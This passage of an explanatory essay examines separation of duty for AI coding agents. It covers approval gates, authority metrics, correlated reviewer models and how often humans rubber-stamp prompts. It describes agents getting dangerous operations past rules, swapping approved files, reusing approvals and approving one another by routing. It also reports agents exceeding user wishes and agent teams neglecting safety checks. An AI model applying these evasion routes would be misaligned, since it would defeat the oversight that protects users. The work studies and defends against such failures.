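4. An auditor regularly reviews the log and reports anything unresolved.

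This arrangement was based on imperial China, where one department drafted decrees, another reviewed them and a third carried them out. The gate is an ordinary program that doesn't consult a language model. The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the log.

Jing tested the design on 313 cases. They include 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 attempts to get a dangerous operation past the rules. The rest attack the approvals themselves or break part of the system, for example by removing the policy file. Of the 122 attempts to get past the rules, 117 could run, and the table gives the success rate for those.

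| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| Four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The operating system's sandbox limits where the agent's commands can write. It accounts for the whole drop from 30.8 to 7.7 percent, although it doesn't review or approve anything. It also caused all the refusals of normal tasks, which Jing traces to some folders where the gate allowed work but the sandbox didn't.

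The 7.7 percent comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that tested it took effect (7.6 percent), but they weren't the five the simulation had predicted. The overall rate is therefore more reliable than the predictions for individual attacks.

These figures count a request for human approval as permission, because an agent working alone might grant its own request. By the same count, three language models that had only an instruction to seek approval permitted 78.1 percent of dangerous operations. When Jing gave a model the same case five times, all five answers agreed in only 49 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model, whereas a fixed rule always gives the same answer.

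### Approvals tied to exact bytes

An approval is useful only if the executor runs what the gate approved. In an early version of Jing's system, the approval identified the intended operation but not the contents of the file to be run, so the agent could change the file after it was approved.

To prevent this, the gate now computes a digest of the file, a short fingerprint that depends on every byte. The executor recomputes the digest just before it runs the file, and refuses if the two differ. With this second check, the system stopped 90.3 percent of attacks on approvals, up from 61.3 percent. The check made no difference to the attacks in the table, which don't involve changing an approved file.

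Each approval also works only once, just as a supervisor's signature on one payment voucher doesn't authorise the next payment. An earlier version blocked only 77.8 percent of the agent's attempts to reuse an old approval. The executor now records when it has used an approval, and the system blocks all attempts at reuse.

Both checks depend on the log, as history-based separation of duty always has. When eight processes wrote to Jing's log at once, 31 percent of the records disappeared without warning. A lock that lets only one process write at a time prevented this loss but made each write about four and a half times slower.

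### Counting who has to take part

Jing's benchmark measures whether attacks succeed. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) instead measures which parties, called principals, must take part before a system can do something. A principal may be a user, an agent or a reviewer.

A set of parties is sufficient for an outcome if its members can bring it about without anyone else. It is a minimal sufficient coalition if this stops being true when any member leaves. For a list of outcomes X, let X′ be those that the system can produce. Let *m*(*x*) be the size of the smallest coalition for outcome *x*, and *d*(*p*, *x*) the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes party *p*. If there is no such coalition, 1/*d*(*p*, *x*) counts as zero. The framework has three measures:

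- System Authority is |X′| / |X|, the share of outcomes that the system can produce.
- Authority Separation is the average of *m*(*x*) over X′.
- Principal Authority is the average of 1/*d*(*p*, *x*) over X, which shows how much party *p* can do, alone or with others.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that owes a client compensation. The only outcome is that the money reaches the client's account.

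| Bank's system | Minimal coalition | System Authority | Authority Separation | Case handler's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the case handler can't pay | none | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| B: the case handler pays directly | {handler} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: a reviewer must approve | {handler, reviewer} | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

The bank can do more in B than in A. In C it can do the same things as in B, but the case handler needs a colleague. A policy that requires *k* parties for an outcome holds if and only if *m*(*x*) ≥ *k* or the system can't produce the outcome.

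### What the settings of coding agents change

Chen and colleagues applied these measures to 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading stored passwords, in three programming agents. The table shows some of the 13 configurations.

| Configuration | Outcomes possible, out of 599 | Average number of parties needed | Assistant's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks the user | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
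| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 1.993 | 0.468 |

Despite its name, Codex's "Full Access" mode adds only two outcomes. The important change is that the assistant no longer needs the user. When Codex asks the user, the assistant can produce 318 outcomes alone and needs the user for another 279, which gives it an authority of (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764. With Full Access, it can produce all 599 alone.

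OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the normal tool for editing files. But the agent keeps its shell, which can also edit files, so Plan allows exactly the same outcomes as Build. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell and allows only 76 outcomes.

Codex can also use a model called the Guardian to review requests in place of the user. All three figures in the table are the same in this mode as when Codex asks the user. However, the Guardian can produce 134 of the outcomes by itself, so it also needs to be checked.

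The measures weight every outcome equally, whether it is reading one file or wiping a database. They also count a reviewer as one full party even if it approves everything. An Authority Separation of 2 therefore means only that a second party has to agree, and that party may never refuse.

### Copies that replicate authority

An agent can start other agents to share its work. In Codex, eligible child agents inherit the parent's permissions, so if the parent has an authority score of 0.764, each of them does too. The parent's score doesn't change, because the parent can still do everything it could before.

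Chen and colleagues call this authority replication. It lets more parties act alone without increasing the number that must agree. In Gemini's Yolo mode, by contrast, adding a model reviewer reduces the assistant's authority from 0.916 to 0.468, because the assistant needs the reviewer for almost everything.

A child agent's job title can hide replication. OpenCode's Explore agent is for looking through a project's code, but it can produce all 537 outcomes without help. If a company divided a purchase among four such agents, its records would show four names, but there would be no separation of duty because any one of the agents could complete the purchase alone.

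### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Suppose an action does need two parties, and each is a model that misses a fraction *q* of dangerous actions. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the fraction that both miss is

*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*).

If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of dangerous actions (*q* = 0.2) and their misses are independent, the pair lets through 4 percent. If their misses are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed, and the pair lets through 20 percent.

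A model is a particularly poor second party when it reviews its own action in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models often rate an action they have just taken as safer or more correct than the same action presented in a new conversation. In one test, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed an injected instruction. Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. A reviewer should therefore at least start with a fresh context, even if it is the same model.

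Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a weak reviewer with a strong one may therefore reduce the reviewer's error rate, *q*, but increase the correlation between its errors and those of other models, ρ.

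*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Approving actions is a different task from forecasting, but if the misses of the pair in the example had a correlation of 0.77, the pair would let through 16.3 percent of dangerous actions, compared with 7.2 percent at a correlation of 0.2.

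Polling more models doesn't necessarily produce more accurate answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

A second model can still find errors that the first one misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent.

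Part of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair, because Song's program compared each finding with a description in Korean, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first round were in English. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so using a different model as the reviewer helps only if that model is good enough.

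### Reviewers that read the same text

If the model that proposes an action and the model that approves it read the same injected instruction, both may obey it. The attacker would then control both the proposal and the approval, which is worse than two clerks believing the same forged invoice.

The reviewer model in Claude Code's auto mode receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The system removes tool results because injected instructions usually arrive there. It also removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to approve something.

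For example, a web page might tell the agent to send the user's passwords to a certain address. The reviewer doesn't see the page, but it sees that the user asked for help with a program and that the agent is trying to send out passwords, which is enough to refuse. But if the agent tries to cancel "job 123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number in a reliable list or guessed it.

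In tests, this reviewer stopped only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

### Agents that approve one another

Jing quotes a warning from the cyber-risk company Kovrr that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". An agent may be able to start another agent and ask it for approval, rather than having to find an accomplice. Jing's experiments don't cover collusion between agents.

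Delegation between agents can mislead a reviewer even when neither agent has bad intent. The second agent receives the first agent's request as if it came from its user, so a reviewer that watches only the second agent would conclude that the user had asked for the action. Claude Code therefore also reviews the request when the first agent delegates it, while it is still clear that the user never made it. It checks again when the second agent returns its result, in case that agent read something hostile while working.

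Platforms also have to decide which parties count as separate. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users that their approval of a pull request by Copilot, GitHub's programming agent, doesn't count toward the number of approvals a project requires, so another reviewer has to approve it. This treats the user and the user's agent as one party, which resembles Simon and Zurko's advice to group identities by owner.

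Since September 2026, software can fill that reviewer's role. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), an administrator can let Copilot's approval count toward the number a project requires. The setting is off by default, and an approval lapses if someone changes the code afterwards, much like Jing's approvals for exact bytes. If a project requires only one approval and turns the setting on, an employee's code can be merged without a second person seeing it.

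### Teams without personal liability

Bank officers had a reason to check payments because they were personally liable, but nobody can fine or dismiss an agent. An instruction can make an agent responsible for a task, but when the task is divided, the most important check may not be assigned to anyone.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers on the same jobs, all running the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below about $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

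Teams of agents usually made less safe choices than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs written by teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs written by single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, but only about 1 and 5 points with two older or smaller models.

The teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Agents in teams tended to keep to their assigned tasks, even when they saw harm they would have tried to prevent if working alone.

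On a second job, a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Neglected checks explained less of the difference on this job. Tests of a single agent therefore don't show how a team running the same model will behave, and a small gap on one job doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file.

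The safety lead can write any part of the program and also judges whether the result is safe, which fits poorly with separation of duty. This arrangement worked in tests where every agent was cooperative, but if an attacker took over the safety lead, no other agent would have the authority to overrule it. In a separate test on consulting proposals, Srinivasan and colleagues placed an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation, making its role closer to that of an independent auditor. With Claude Opus 4.1, these teams scored higher on ethics than a single agent. All the experiments used Claude models, so other companies' models may divide responsibility differently.

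### How often people approve

A human reviewer can be held liable and doesn't share a model's training. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless actions, so this figure doesn't measure how often users approve by mistake.

To measure errors, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while the reviewer in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers refused about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

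The study comes from the company that sells auto mode. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work.

Requiring approval from both the automated reviewer and a tired human tester would have stopped 943 commands, just six more than the automated reviewer alone. The testers caught only 5 percent of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, less than their overall rate, so those commands were also hard for people to catch.

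Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64 percent said they often approve at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, the figure was still 61 percent. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved actions this way, compared with 43 percent of the others. The survey can't show why, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

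*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. A system that widens an agent's rights after 100 approvals in a row may therefore be giving it more access because the user is tired.

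### Reviewers that differ in kind

A second party adds the most protection when it fails for different reasons from the first. A fixed program can't tire or be persuaded, but it can't judge whether "clean up my branches" permits deleting a colleague's work. A model can interpret the request but may share the agent's errors. The person who made the request knows what they meant, but they can catch a mistake only if they read what they are approving.

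*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested these differences with twelve small language models, each of which checked every payment against one of three independent records. Models that read the same record tended to fail together, so the study compared rules that count approvals with rules that count the different records behind them. Requiring approvals based on at least two different records was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and blocked fewer correct payments (0.9 percent, compared with 7.4 percent). No rule that combined only the twelve models withstood every attack in the study, but adding an ordinary program that compares the payment's fields made such a rule possible.

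Accountants have long checked payments against records that the person requesting the money doesn't control. For AI reviewers, having such independent evidence may matter more than how many reviewers there are or which companies made them.

The email agent could use all three kinds of reviewer. A program would check the recipient and the session's label, and tie each approval to the exact text of one message. A model given the user's request but not the strangers' mail would check whether the message fits the request. The user would decide only the remaining cases, such as a message that sends private information to a new address.

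People seem to do better with fewer and clearer decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of permission prompts. Developers in the survey who inspect the exact changes to their code were also less likely to approve dangerous commands. A prompt that shows the full message and its recipient gives the user something similar to inspect.

All these reviewers check whether an action fits the request and the records. But the request may be dishonest. For example, an employee may ask an agent to pay a supplier that the employee secretly owns, and the payment may go through even if the agent and its reviewers all work correctly. Preventing this requires a second person who has the authority to refuse the request and something to lose by approving it.
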